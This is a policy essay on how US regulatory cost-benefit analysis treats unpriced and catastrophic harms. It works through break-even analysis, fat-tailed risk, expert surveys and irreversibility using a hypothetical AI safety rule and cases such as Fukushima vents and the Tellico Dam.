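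EPA has to consider both costs and benefits, but the courts have never settled how, according to Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush. His comments to NPR, quoted by his law firm, Bracewell (2026), describe a difficulty for the environmental groups. The Environmental Defense Fund therefore relies partly on a general duty to explain a change of policy. EPA departed from its guidelines on economic analysis, which run to more than 400 pages, without mentioning them. The petition also cites a section of the Clean Air Act on periodic reports about the law's effects, where Congress barred EPA from giving a benefit a default value of zero unless specific data support it. The groups admit that this ban doesn't apply directly to the turbine rule, but it shows that Congress once worried about the same problem.

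### The court that would not accept zero

The closest precedent is *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA*, which the federal appeals court for the western states decided in 2008. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had set fuel economy standards for light trucks, including many SUVs. Trucks that burn less fuel emit less carbon dioxide, but NHTSA gave this benefit no dollar value because estimates of its value varied widely.

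The court found this arbitrary. In the passage that the Environmental Defense Fund quotes, the judges accepted that there was a range of values, but held that the value of cutting carbon emissions was "certainly not zero". They noted that NHTSA had priced other uncertain effects, such as crashes, noise and congestion. They wrote that an agency that relies on cost-benefit analysis "cannot put a thumb on the scale" by undervaluing the benefits of stricter standards and overvaluing the costs.

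This reasoning applies only when there is some evidence of a value above zero and the agency has already priced other things just as uncertain. The turbine rule meets both conditions. EPA itself had published a range for the health benefits fourteen months earlier, and it priced costs that it partly had to guess. The decision doesn't bind the judges in Washington, and it would give less help to someone demanding a price on an AI catastrophe. A judge might agree that avoiding an engineered epidemic is worth more than zero, but may also find it reasonable for an agency to leave the figure out if experts disagree enormously about how likely the epidemic is.

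### A budget with no benefits in it

Even when an agency does put a dollar value on a benefit, that value doesn't count in one of the tests the agency now faces. Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed in January 2025, limits the total cost of new rules, counting savings from repeals but not benefits. As OIRA quotes it, the order required the total for that fiscal year to be "significantly less than zero". An agency must also offset the cost of any new rule by eliminating existing costs from at least ten old ones, as far as the law allows.

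The imagined AI safety rule costs $2 billion a year. To issue it, an agency would have to remove $2 billion a year in costs from at least ten other rules, whether the AI rule prevented ten deaths a year or ten million. If a later administration repealed the AI rule, it would earn a credit of $2 billion, with nothing deducted for the deaths. (The order exempts rules on national security functions, so an agency might escape the budget if it could present the rule as one of those.)

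A harm therefore counts as zero in this budget, whether or not it has a dollar value. The ordinary cost-benefit test still applies, and a good estimate of a rule's benefits can help it pass that test, but the estimate can't make room for the rule in the budget.

### Freedom without a price

People who want fewer rules also rely on values they can't price. In October 2025, OIRA sent agencies a memorandum, M-25-36, on how to repeal rules faster. It encourages them to consider the freedom that people and firms regain when a rule is repealed, and accepts that they can sometimes assess this only in words. Restoring freedom of choice in the marketplace could be "a very important qualitative advantage" that the economic figures don't include. OIRA also suggests that a rule about the American flag on wine and spirits labels would probably involve only dignity, so an agency could analyse it without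 numbers. The memorandum lists more innovation in AI among the wider effects of deregulating energy.

This is reasonable in principle, because freedom matters and nobody has a good price for it. The dignity of a job applicant whom a hiring system rejects because of race also matters and has no good price. So if an agency can count unpriced freedom as a reason to repeal a rule, it can also count unpriced deaths and wrongs as reasons to keep one.

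In the memorandum, OIRA also warns agencies not to avoid numbers when they can get them. It uses pesticide disposal as its example of a subject that needs quantified analysis, because an agency can calculate the costs of disposal and compare them with the harm that disposal prevents. Less than three months later, EPA issued the turbine rule without health values it had already calculated for the proposal. That seems inconsistent with OIRA's advice.

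### How often the numbers decide

This matters less if officials rarely act on the totals, and a good deal of evidence suggests that they seldom do. The economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the research in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (2008) and found that economic analysis seldom decides a rule. Masur and Posner's survey supports this, since agencies left gaps in the figures for nearly every major rule in it and issued the rules anyway.

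Financial regulation offers a closer parallel to AI, because its main benefit is often a lower chance of a rare disaster. After the 2008 crisis, US regulators adopted the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit. They did not put a dollar value on avoiding another crisis, and the rule survived. But Congress had ordered the regulators to write it, and they did not have to send it to OIRA. An AI rule might not have these advantages.

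Officials can also ignore a number they do have. When EPA repealed its endangerment finding, the legal basis for its climate rules, Trump announced savings of more than $1.3 trillion. According to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, EPA's own analysis showed that the costs of repealing the vehicle standards exceeded those savings.

Holmstead believes this is normal. He told Axios that in recent years EPA had mostly used monetized benefits to win public and political support for its rules and had not really based decisions on them. He expects outcomes to stay the same under the new policy. EPA could not openly have based the national air quality standards on the estimates, because the Clean Air Act forbids it to consider costs when it sets them. Hubbell agrees that the change does not directly affect whether those standards are legal.

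But Holmstead also told Axios that the policy may take away an argument that opponents would otherwise use against the Trump EPA. Hubbell and Krupnick recount that in 2024 EPA told the public a tighter particle standard would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and yield as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Anyone who wants to relax the standard has to explain those figures away. Numbers sometimes matter inside government too. Viscusi's new values for deaths saved OSHA's chemical labelling rule in 1983, and Hubbell says that benefit estimates help EPA choose the broad direction of its policies.

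So officials give an unpriced harm whatever weight they like, rather than always treating it as zero. An agency can issue a rule it wants without pricing the main benefit, or leave the deaths out of its total when it wants to weaken a rule. An unpriced harm literally counts as zero only in the published totals and in the budget under Executive Order 14192, where pricing it wouldn't help. A determined agency could still issue the AI safety rule without pricing the engineered epidemic, but the rule would be easier to repeal, because the next administration could announce a saving of $2 billion a year without contradicting any official estimate of the lives at stake.

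## Can a catastrophe of unknown probability be put into the sum?

To include a disaster in a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst multiplies the damage it would do by its probability to get the expected loss. A safety rule's benefit is the amount by which it lowers that loss. Analysts estimate the probability of car crashes by counting past crashes. No epidemic has yet come from a pathogen designed with an AI system's help, and no developer has permanently lost control of an AI system, so analysts have no past cases of either to count.

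The absence of a catastrophe so far is, by itself, only weak evidence that the probability is low. A disaster with a 1 percent chance each year has about a 90 percent chance of not happening in a given decade, and one with a 0.01 percent chance each year has a 99.9 percent chance of not happening. Ten years without a disaster are therefore almost as likely in the first case as in the second, although the expected loss is a hundred times larger.

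In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) distinguishes uncertainty, where officials can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, from ignorance, where they can't list the outcomes either. An engineered epidemic is mostly a case of uncertainty, since epidemiologists know roughly what epidemics do, while permanent loss of control over AI is closer to ignorance.

### Working back from the cost

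Break-even analysis avoids the missing probability by starting from the rule's cost. The analyst asks how far the rule would have to lower the yearly probability of the disaster to pay for itself:

needed cut in yearly probability = yearly cost of the rule ÷ damage from one disaster

Take the imagined AI safety rule, which costs $2 billion a year, and an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people. At a value of a statistical life of $13 million, the damage is $1.3 trillion. Dividing $2 billion by $1.3 trillion gives about 0.0015, so the rule pays if it cuts the yearly probability by about 0.15 percentage points, for instance from 0.40 percent to 0.25 percent. Put another way, it has to prevent one such epidemic every 650 years. (Subtracting the $300 million of benefits that the agency could already price lowers the needed cut to 0.13 points.)

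| Deaths in the disaster | Damage at $13 million per death | Needed cut in yearly probability | Disasters the rule must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $13 billion | 15 percentage points | One every 6.5 years |
| 100,000 | $1.3 trillion | 0.15 points | One every 650 years |
| 10 million | $130 trillion | 0.0015 points | One every 65,000 years |

The 2003 Circular A-4 tells agencies to do this calculation when effects they can't price are likely to be important. The calculation is simple, and it replaces a question nobody can answer (how likely is the epidemic?) with one that people can at least argue about. But someone still has to judge whether testing models and guarding their files would lower the probability by 0.15 points. The result also depends heavily on the size of the disaster the analyst picks, so officials can choose the bottom row if they want the rule or the top row if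 they oppose it.

### Bombs, borders and body scanners

US homeland security agencies have used break-even analysis more than most agencies, because they too must regulate against catastrophes of unknown probability. Farrow and Shapiro (2009) write in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* that security rules had largely not been subject to the usual cost-benefit requirements, partly on the ground that analysts did not understand the probabilities or consequences of attacks well enough.

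In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security proposed to control sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can be used as an explosive. It used the 1995 bombing of the Murrah federal building in Oklahoma City as its scenario. The department valued each death at $6 million at the time, so the 168 deaths came to about $1 billion, and the building and other direct costs raised the total to $1.35 billion. The rule would cost about $95.5 million a year, so it would break even if it prevented one such attack every 14.1 years. Sunstein lists this among many examples in an appendix.

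In the sixteen years before the proposal, the United States had suffered one ammonium nitrate bombing on that scale. If that was the normal rate, the rule could not have paid for itself on this scenario alone even by stopping every such attack, because it needed to prevent one every 14.1 years. The department could reasonably have expected more frequent or worse attacks, but then the argument for the rule would rest on that expectation and not on the 14.1-year figure.

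A Coast Guard rule on electronic card readers at ports had an easier test to pass. It would cost $26.5 million a year, and the Coast Guard estimated the average damage from an attack at about $3.5 billion, so the rule had to prevent one attack every 131 years to break even.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had used body scanners at airports for years when a federal appeals court ordered it to go through formal rulemaking. Economists at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, complained that the agency's analysis of the scanners relied on anecdotes and classified reports and lacked even a break-even calculation. The final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), includes a calculation of how many attacks the scanners would have to prevent to justify their cost, about $2.1 billion from 2008 to 2017. Congress's audit office,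 GAO, notes that the calculation leaves out the indirect and wider economic costs of an attack. This makes the scanners look harder to justify than they are, since each attack they prevent would have cost more than TSA counted.

These calculations all use a few chosen attacks. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), at the RAND Corporation, considered far more in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, which assesses a rule on the documents that travellers must show at US land borders. They borrowed a model that insurers use to price terrorism cover. It assigns a probability and a loss to each combination of dozens of attack types and several thousand targets. The expected losses total $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, and the rule would have to reduce them by 7 to 13 percent to break even.

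This approach also accounts for attackers who change their plans. A guard at one building may only send the bomber to the next, and an analyst who looks at only one scenario would count that as an attack prevented. Similarly, if American developers block an attacker under the AI rule, the attacker may turn to a capable model from a developer abroad, and the probability of an epidemic would fall by less than the American developers' own test results suggest.

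But the insurers' model relies on the probabilities that break-even analysis was supposed to do without. They come from experts who meet twice a year to judge what terrorists want and can do. LaTourrette and Willis show how much the result depends on them. If the expected loss is half the model's estimate, the border rule must remove 14 to 26 percent of it to break even, and if the loss is twice the estimate, only 3.5 to 6.6 percent. They also admit that the method shows only what a rule needs to achieve, not what it will achieve. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) likewise warns that break-even analysis doesn't in itself connect a rule to its expected benefits.

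Agencies have often skipped that step. When the Mercatus Center graded TSA's analysis of a rule on large private aircraft, it gave high marks for break-even calculations on four kinds of attack but zero out of five for evidence that earlier aircraft rules had worked.

### Sunstein's case and Farber's reply

Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012 and saw many of these analyses, thinks break-even analysis is most useful when an agency can defend a lower or upper bound on the unknown value. An agency that could show the AI rule cuts the probability of an epidemic by at least 0.2 points a year would not need the exact figure, because any cut above 0.15 points would justify the rule's cost. Without such a bound, the agency can compare the harm with harms that already have dollar values. If it has no comparison either, it can still publish the conditions under which the rule's benefits would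 justify its costs.

Sunstein concedes that this last kind of analysis may amount to little more than a hunch. He defends it by arguing that readers can see the assumption, dispute it and later check it against what happens. For a rare catastrophe, that check will take a very long time, and even if the AI rule works as hoped, nobody will see the epidemic it prevented.

Sunstein's own example from finance shows how little break-even analysis can settle. Suppose a rule costs between $300 million and $5 billion, and a financial meltdown would cost between $150 billion and $51 trillion, which Sunstein calls realistic figures. With the highest cost and the smallest meltdown, the rule must cut the probability of a meltdown by 1 in 30 to break even. With the lowest cost and the largest meltdown, a cut of 1 in 170,000 is enough. Sunstein reports that some people find 1 in 30 too high and too speculative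 for a single rule. He thinks this depends on how much regulators know in each case, but he accepts that a useful break-even analysis may sometimes be impossible. Coates goes further in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, concluding after working through six financial rules that analysts can only "guesstimate" their effects.

Sunstein nevertheless rejects the idea that regulators who can't prove a benefit should do nothing. People buy insurance without knowing the probability of a fire, and that isn't irrational. This seems right, but the comparison supports cheap precautions better than expensive ones, because a household's premium is small compared with its income.

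Law professor Dan Farber (2014), replying to Sunstein in the same law review with *Breaking Bad*, doubts that officials can set reliable bounds when they can't make a reliable best guess. Agencies failed to foresee terrorists flying airliners into buildings, a deep-water oil well blowing out, or a tsunami causing nuclear meltdowns. Officials in a close-knit agency may talk one another out of taking an unlikely disaster seriously, and each year without one makes the next warning easier to ignore. Once officials settle on a range, they tend to forget anything outside it.

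This matters most when a small chance of a large benefit decides the result. Suppose officials think there is a 90 percent chance that the AI rule cuts the yearly probability of an epidemic by only 0.05 percentage points, and a 10 percent chance that it cuts it by 2 points. The average cut is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.245 points, which is well above the 0.15-point threshold, so the rule passes. An official who asked only whether the rule would probably meet the threshold would reject it, because there is a 90 percent chance that it won't.

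Farber also thinks that break-even analysis encourages agencies to treat a decision as yes or no, as he says the Justice Department did with its standards against prison rape. The AI rule might pass a break-even test at $2 billion a year even though a $500 million version, with only the weapons tests and the protection of model files, would reduce the risk nearly as much. A $4 billion version might be better still. An agency can find out only by repeating the calculation for each version and comparing the extra cost with the extra reduction in risk.

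He also points out that Sunstein offers no evidence that officials decide better with break-even analysis than without it. Both men argue about how people ought to reason, and neither cites an experiment that tests his argument. In *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, Revesz (2014) takes a middle position: he welcomes the technique as long as agencies don't use it as an excuse to stop the research they need to quantify benefits. For AI, that research would include trials of how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work, which are expensive but possible.

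Neither Sunstein nor Farber solves the problem of agencies failing to propose a rule in the first place, since an agency does a break-even analysis only for a rule it has decided to propose. Livermore's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) argues that the most consequential decision about a catastrophic risk is usually the decision not to act, and that nobody does a cost-benefit analysis of that decision. He lists advanced AI among the risks where he thinks governments have neglected steps that would pass even the existing tests. He proposes that OIRA look for such risks, as it did under George W. Bush when it sent agencies letters prompting them to regulate.

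### When the expected loss has no finite value

The problem may be worse than not knowing the probability. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite, so cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer. He called this the dismal theorem.

Like the Ramsey formula for discount rates, the theorem assumes that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. The dollar's value is proportional to *C*^(−η), where *C* is consumption and η is the same number as in the Ramsey formula. With η = 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its present level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. As consumption approaches zero, the value of a dollar grows without limit.

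Whether the expected value is finite then depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink:

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Probability if extremes fade slowly | Contribution | Probability if extremes fade fast | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |

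The contributions add up to a little over 1 if the probability of extreme outcomes falls quickly. But if it falls slowly, which statisticians call a fat tail, each further step down adds ten times as much as the one before, and the total has no limit.

Weitzman showed why a fat tail might be hard to avoid. Suppose future growth follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose extremes fade very fast. An economist who knew exactly how wide the curve was would get a finite answer. But the economist has to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and must allow for the chance that it is much larger than the estimate. Averaging over the possible widths produces Student's *t*-distribution, which has fat tails. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount removes them. It follows that people today should give up almost everything they have to make future consumption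 a little more secure.

Weitzman didn't recommend this. He showed that the total becomes finite if one sets a limit on how bad things can get, a limit he linked to something like the value of a statistical life for civilization as a whole. But the total then depends almost entirely on where the limit lies, and the data provide no information about that.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, objected to the theorem's assumptions. He argued that if the value of a dollar grew without limit as consumption approached zero, people would pay nearly all their income to remove even the tiniest chance of extinction, say from an asteroid, which they don't do. He also thought fat tails alone were not enough to produce the theorem's result, since a society that sees a disaster developing can learn from it and change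 course.

His second objection is stronger for climate change than for AI. Temperatures rise over decades, and governments can cut emissions faster if warming is worse than expected. An engineered epidemic could spread around the world in weeks, and losing control of an AI system might itself remove the chance to correct the mistake.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck put a limit on the value of an extra dollar and found that the fat tail then mattered much less. With such a limit, people might even pay more to avoid a thin-tailed risk than a fat-tailed one, because ordinary bad outcomes also count. Pindyck also pointed out that climate change is only one possible catastrophe, alongside nuclear terrorism and pandemics, and that society couldn't afford to act on all of them if the theorem justified spending nearly everything on each.

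Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that the infinity comes from the formula and is no guide to how much anyone should spend. But part of Weitzman's argument still matters for an AI rule, because an analyst's choice about where to cut off the worst outcomes may change the total more than all the evidence does. If an analysis reports one expected loss without stating the cut-off, readers can't see the most important decision in it.

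### A filter for a melted reactor

Nuclear regulators had to make a decision of this kind after three reactors melted down at Fukushima in March 2011. In the older type of boiling-water reactor used there, operators may have to release steam to stop the containment from bursting, and after a meltdown the steam carries radioactive particles. A filter on the vent can trap most of them. Several European countries, including Sweden and Germany, had fitted such filters long before the disaster.

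In November 2012 the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended filtered vents for 31 American reactors with similar containments, at a cost of roughly $15 million each. NRC rules generally allow a new safety requirement for an existing plant only if it substantially improves safety at a justified cost. The staff calculated that the benefits they could price were less than the cost, but argued that unpriced considerations made up the difference, above all the value of another barrier when other defences fail and the uncertainty about how accidents develop.

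The priced benefits were low mainly because the estimated probability of a meltdown was low. Risk models like the NRC's put it at about 1 in 50,000 a year for a typical American reactor. The historical rate is higher. By 2011, five large power reactors (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) had melted down in about 14,500 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about 1 in every 3,000. Neither number is clearly right. The historical rate may overstate the risk at American plants, because none shares Chernobyl's design and the three Fukushima meltdowns had one cause. But the models may understate it, because they had given little indication that a single wave could disable three reactors. Using the historical rate instead of the modelled one would multiply the estimated benefit of a filter by about seventeen.

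The commissioners did not accept the recommendation. In March 2013 they chose a cheaper measure, ordering the plants to install vents that would keep working during a meltdown, and told the staff to consider filtering in a separate rulemaking. They also asked the staff for a paper on how the agency should use factors it can't quantify. In August 2015 they ended the filtering rulemaking, after a new staff analysis found that the remaining risk to the public was far below the agency's safety goals.

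Supporters of pricing could say that the system worked, since a more careful analysis confirmed that the filters weren't worth it. Critics could reply that this reassuring result came from the same kind of model that Fukushima had called into question. Either way, the unpriced reasons did not prevail, even though expert staff supported them and the disaster was recent. An AI regulator's staff would probably find it harder to persuade decision-makers with such reasons, since they have no AI disaster to point to.

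### Looking only at the worst case

If probabilities are so unreliable, a decision maker might ignore them and follow the maximin rule, which means picking the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. People often invoke this rule when they call for precaution against catastrophe.

Applied strictly, maximin rejects the AI safety rule. Without the rule, the worst outcome is an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. With it, the worst outcome is the same epidemic plus $2 billion in costs, because testing makes the epidemic less likely but not impossible. Maximin compares only worst outcomes, so the lower probability doesn't count. It favours only measures that eliminate the worst case, such as a complete ban on capable models. But a ban has a terrible worst case of its own, a natural pandemic for which a banned model would have found the vaccine.

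A more sensible version compares theories about the risk instead of single outcomes. Farber describes a method called α-maxmin. The decision maker calculates each option's expected result under the most pessimistic theory and the most optimistic one, then takes a weighted average of the two, where α is the weight on the pessimistic result. Suppose pessimistic experts put the yearly chance of the epidemic at 1 percent, optimistic experts put it at 0.01 percent, and both groups think the rule would halve the chance.

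| | Expected yearly loss, alarmed experts | Expected yearly loss, relaxed experts |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $13 billion | $0.13 billion |
| Rule, including its $2 billion cost | $8.5 billion | $2.07 billion |

The rule comes out ahead if α is above about 0.30. Farber likes the method because it forces officials to consider both extremes and show how much weight they give each. He also admits that interest groups would have a reason to exaggerate their preferred scenario. But in this example, an official who chooses an α of 0.30 makes the same decision as one who thinks the alarmed experts have a 30 percent chance of being right, so the official still has to put a number on the unknown.

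When the probability of a catastrophe is unknown, an agency can ask experts to estimate it. In expert elicitation, researchers question a panel of specialists in a structured way and record each one's probabilities. EPA did this for the effects of fine particles on death rates. Farber sees the method as a check on groupthink because it brings in people from outside the agency. But EPA's experts had decades of mortality data to interpret, while experts on AI catastrophe have no past cases that could show which of them forecast well.

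### How far apart the AI experts are

The most useful survey for the $2 billion rule covers almost exactly the rule's scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published it in July 2025, with responses from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The median rose to 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, a level OpenAI's o3 model had already reached in April 2025. It fell back to 0.4 percent with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

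The safeguards therefore cut the risk by 1.1 percentage points, about seven times the cut required for the AI rule to break even. The rule would not include DNA screening, so it can't be credited with the whole cut, but a seventh would be enough. If the risk with capable AI is really only 0.3 percent, the rule has to remove half of it to break even. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the benefits from this scenario alone would not cover the rule's costs, even if the rule prevented every such epidemic.

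The answer also depends on whose deaths count. The experts were asked about epidemics anywhere in the world, whereas the 2003 Circular A-4 focuses on US residents. If 4 percent of the 100,000 dead were American, the domestic damage would be $52 billion. To break even, the rule would have to cut the risk by 3.8 percentage points, which is impossible because that is more than twice the whole risk. If the epidemic killed 10 million people worldwide, with the same American share, a cut of only 0.04 points would be enough.

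The estimates for human extinction are much further apart. The same institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022, and the results appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on ordinary political and economic questions, gave 0.38 percent. Months of paid debate hardly brought the two groups' estimates closer. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025. The median answer was 5 percent for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The average was well above that because a minority gave very high figures.

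Prominent individuals differ even more. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. The same month Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which forecasts that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. The second *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, still recorded deep disagreement about how likely a loss of control is.

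Some of these people mean extinction and others a wider range of disasters, and Amodei gave no date, so their estimates are not strictly comparable. A rough conversion still shows how the spread affects the break-even result. Counting only the 340 million people now living in the United States, at $13 million each, extinction would cost about $4,400 trillion, though this may not be a sensible way to value it. A rule that costs $2 billion a year would then have to cut the yearly probability of extinction by about 1 in 2.2 million to break even. The table compares this rule with a far more drastic policy that costs $200 billion a year.

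| Estimate | Rough yearly chance | Share of the risk a $2 billion rule must remove | Share a $200 billion policy must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.9% | 93% |
| AI experts, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 0.1% | 12% |
| Amodei's 25%, if spread over 25 years and taken to mean extinction | 1 in 90 | 0.004% | 0.4% |

The experts' disagreement barely affects the case for the cheap rule. Even on the superforecasters' figure, the rule needs to remove less than a hundredth of the risk to justify its cost. But a hundredth of a small risk is far too little to measure, so regulators could claim that almost any rule that sounds relevant to extinction passes, even a useless one. The disagreement matters much more for the expensive policy. On Amodei's figure, a slight reduction in the risk would justify its cost, while on the superforecasters' figure it would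 have to remove nearly all of the risk.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that governments should not use such probabilities because there are no comparable past events from which to derive them and no accepted theory from which to calculate them. They regard the figures as feelings expressed as numbers. Their argument is good against any official who would choose the $200 billion policy because one expert said 25 percent, but weaker against the epidemic estimates, which concern a familiar kind of disaster and a specific set of safeguards. An agency could publish the full range of those estimates and show which ones would make the rule fail.

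## How should harms that cannot be undone be counted?

The calculations so far treat a decision as a single choice between acting and not acting. Often an official can also wait, learn more and choose later. The option to wait is worth most when one of the choices cannot be undone, but an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can easily leave it out.

### The value of waiting

The standard account comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve or open to clear-cutting. If they preserve the forest now, they can still allow logging next year, but they cannot restore an ancient forest once it is cut. If they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, logging it now has an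 extra cost, because they lose the chance to use what they learn. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Claude Henry also published the idea in 1974.

Suppose a company can deploy an AI system now or a year from now. The system brings a gain of $10 billion in each year it is in use. There is a 30 percent chance that it has a flaw that will cause a loss of $50 billion in the second year, and nobody can prevent the loss once the system is deployed. The table ignores discounting.

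| Choice | Sound system (70%) | Flawed system (30%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 − 50 = −30 | 5 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, deploy anyway | 10 | 10 − 50 = −40 | −5 |
| Wait, learn the truth, deploy only if sound | 10 | 0 | 7 |

An ordinary analysis compares only the first two rows and favors deployment, because 5 is more than 0. A fuller analysis includes the last row, where the company waits. Waiting gives up the first year's gain but avoids the loss, and the result averages 7, so the company should wait.

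If the company learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same 30 percent risk a year later with only one year of gains left. Deploying then would lose 5 on average, so the company would not deploy, and waiting would be worth 0. Deploying now is again the best choice. The quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, 7 − 0 = 7. A related measure from finance compares waiting and learning with the best alternative, deploying now, and gives 7 − 5 = 2. Traeger (2014) works out the exact relation between the two measures in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*.

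The case for waiting depends on irreversibility as much as on learning. If the company could withdraw a flawed system before it did any damage, deploying now would be better than waiting, because it would bring 10 in the first year and a 70 percent chance of another 10, for an expected total of 17.

The result also depends on how many flawed systems the test catches. If the test never rejects a sound system, waiting is better than deploying now only if the test catches at least five out of six flawed ones. That is a demanding standard for the safety tests in the $2 billion AI rule, although a smaller first-year gain would lower it.

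Quasi-option value helps less when the probability is unknown. In the example, deployment passes the ordinary analysis if the chance of a flaw is below 40 percent, and passes the fuller analysis if it is below 25 percent. With a loss of 50,000 instead of 50, these limits fall to 0.04 percent and 0.02 percent. In that case, counting the value of waiting halves the risk the company should accept, which is a modest correction when experts' estimates of the risk differ a hundredfold.

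### Two meanings of irreversibility

In a sense, every loss is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. In an essay that builds on his 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. He argues that people who worry about irreversible harm usually mean one of two more specific things.

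One kind of irreversible harm is the loss of an option, as in the redwood example, and it justifies paying a premium to stay flexible. The other is the loss of something irreplaceable. When a tiger species dies out, people don't think any sum of money would leave the world as it was. Sunstein calls such losses incommensurable with money, though he doesn't think they are infinitely bad, since people spend only a limited amount on protecting tigers, and even on protecting their own children.

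Losing something irreplaceable is different from losing the chance to wait and learn more, and either can happen without the other. A developer who bulldozes a Roman mosaic may already know exactly what it is, so the quasi-option value (the value of keeping a choice open while learning more) is zero, but the mosaic cannot be replaced. A company that builds a gas plant gives up the option of waiting for cheaper solar panels, but it loses only money. Human extinction would be the extreme case of both losses, since nobody would be left to learn anything or to replace what was lost.

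An analyst can therefore put the lost option into a cost-benefit analysis with the method above, given probabilities and values. Sunstein admits that the idea of irreplaceability doesn't yield a method. It tells officials to bear in mind what kind of thing they are trading away, but they still have to decide how much to give up for it. (Whether pricing such things is wrong in itself is a separate question.)

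### A fish against a dam

The United States once tried to protect irreplaceable things without weighing the cost. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 bars federal agencies from actions that would jeopardize a listed species. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, was then building the Tellico Dam, which would flood the only known habitat of the snail darter, a three-inch fish. By January 1977 TVA had committed about $103 million to the project and needed another $13 million to $19 million to finish it, according to GAO's *Costs, Alternatives, and Benefits of the Tellico Water Resources Project* (1977).

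In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped the Tellico Dam, holding that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". The Court refused to make "fine utilitarian calculations" (as quoted by EBSCO, a reference publisher) because Congress had placed an incalculable value on endangered species.

Within months, Congress changed the law to create a committee of senior officials, soon nicknamed the God Squad, that can exempt a project even if a species may die out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), at least five members must agree that there is no reasonable alternative, that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses of action, and that the project matters to a region or the nation. The agency must also have avoided "any irreversible or irretrievable commitment of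 resources" that could rule out alternatives while experts were still studying the danger. This last condition protects the value of waiting without requiring anyone to calculate it.

The committee considered Tellico in January 1979 and unanimously refused an exemption. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1979) reported that the committee's staff had compared the dam with a plan to let the river run free and found their economic benefits and costs comparable. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economist, moved to deny the exemption because the dam's benefits did not "clearly outweigh" those of the river plan. The committee could therefore reject the dam without valuing the fish. The $103 million already spent did not count in the dam's favour either, because no decision could recover it.

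Supporters of the dam then persuaded Congress to exempt it by name, and TVA closed the gates that November. A decade later Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, attributed such outcomes to officials' reluctance to tear down what they have nearly finished. He concluded that courts should sometimes stop a project before its environmental study is complete.

The snail darter survived. TVA had moved some of the fish to another river, biologists found more populations from 1980 onwards, and the government took the fish off the endangered list in 2022. In 2025 Thomas Near of Yale and colleagues concluded that it was not a separate species but an eastern population of the stargazing darter. More knowledge weakened the argument for precaution, which shows that waiting to learn does not always favour the environment, though the Court may still have been right to be cautious given what was known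 in 1978.

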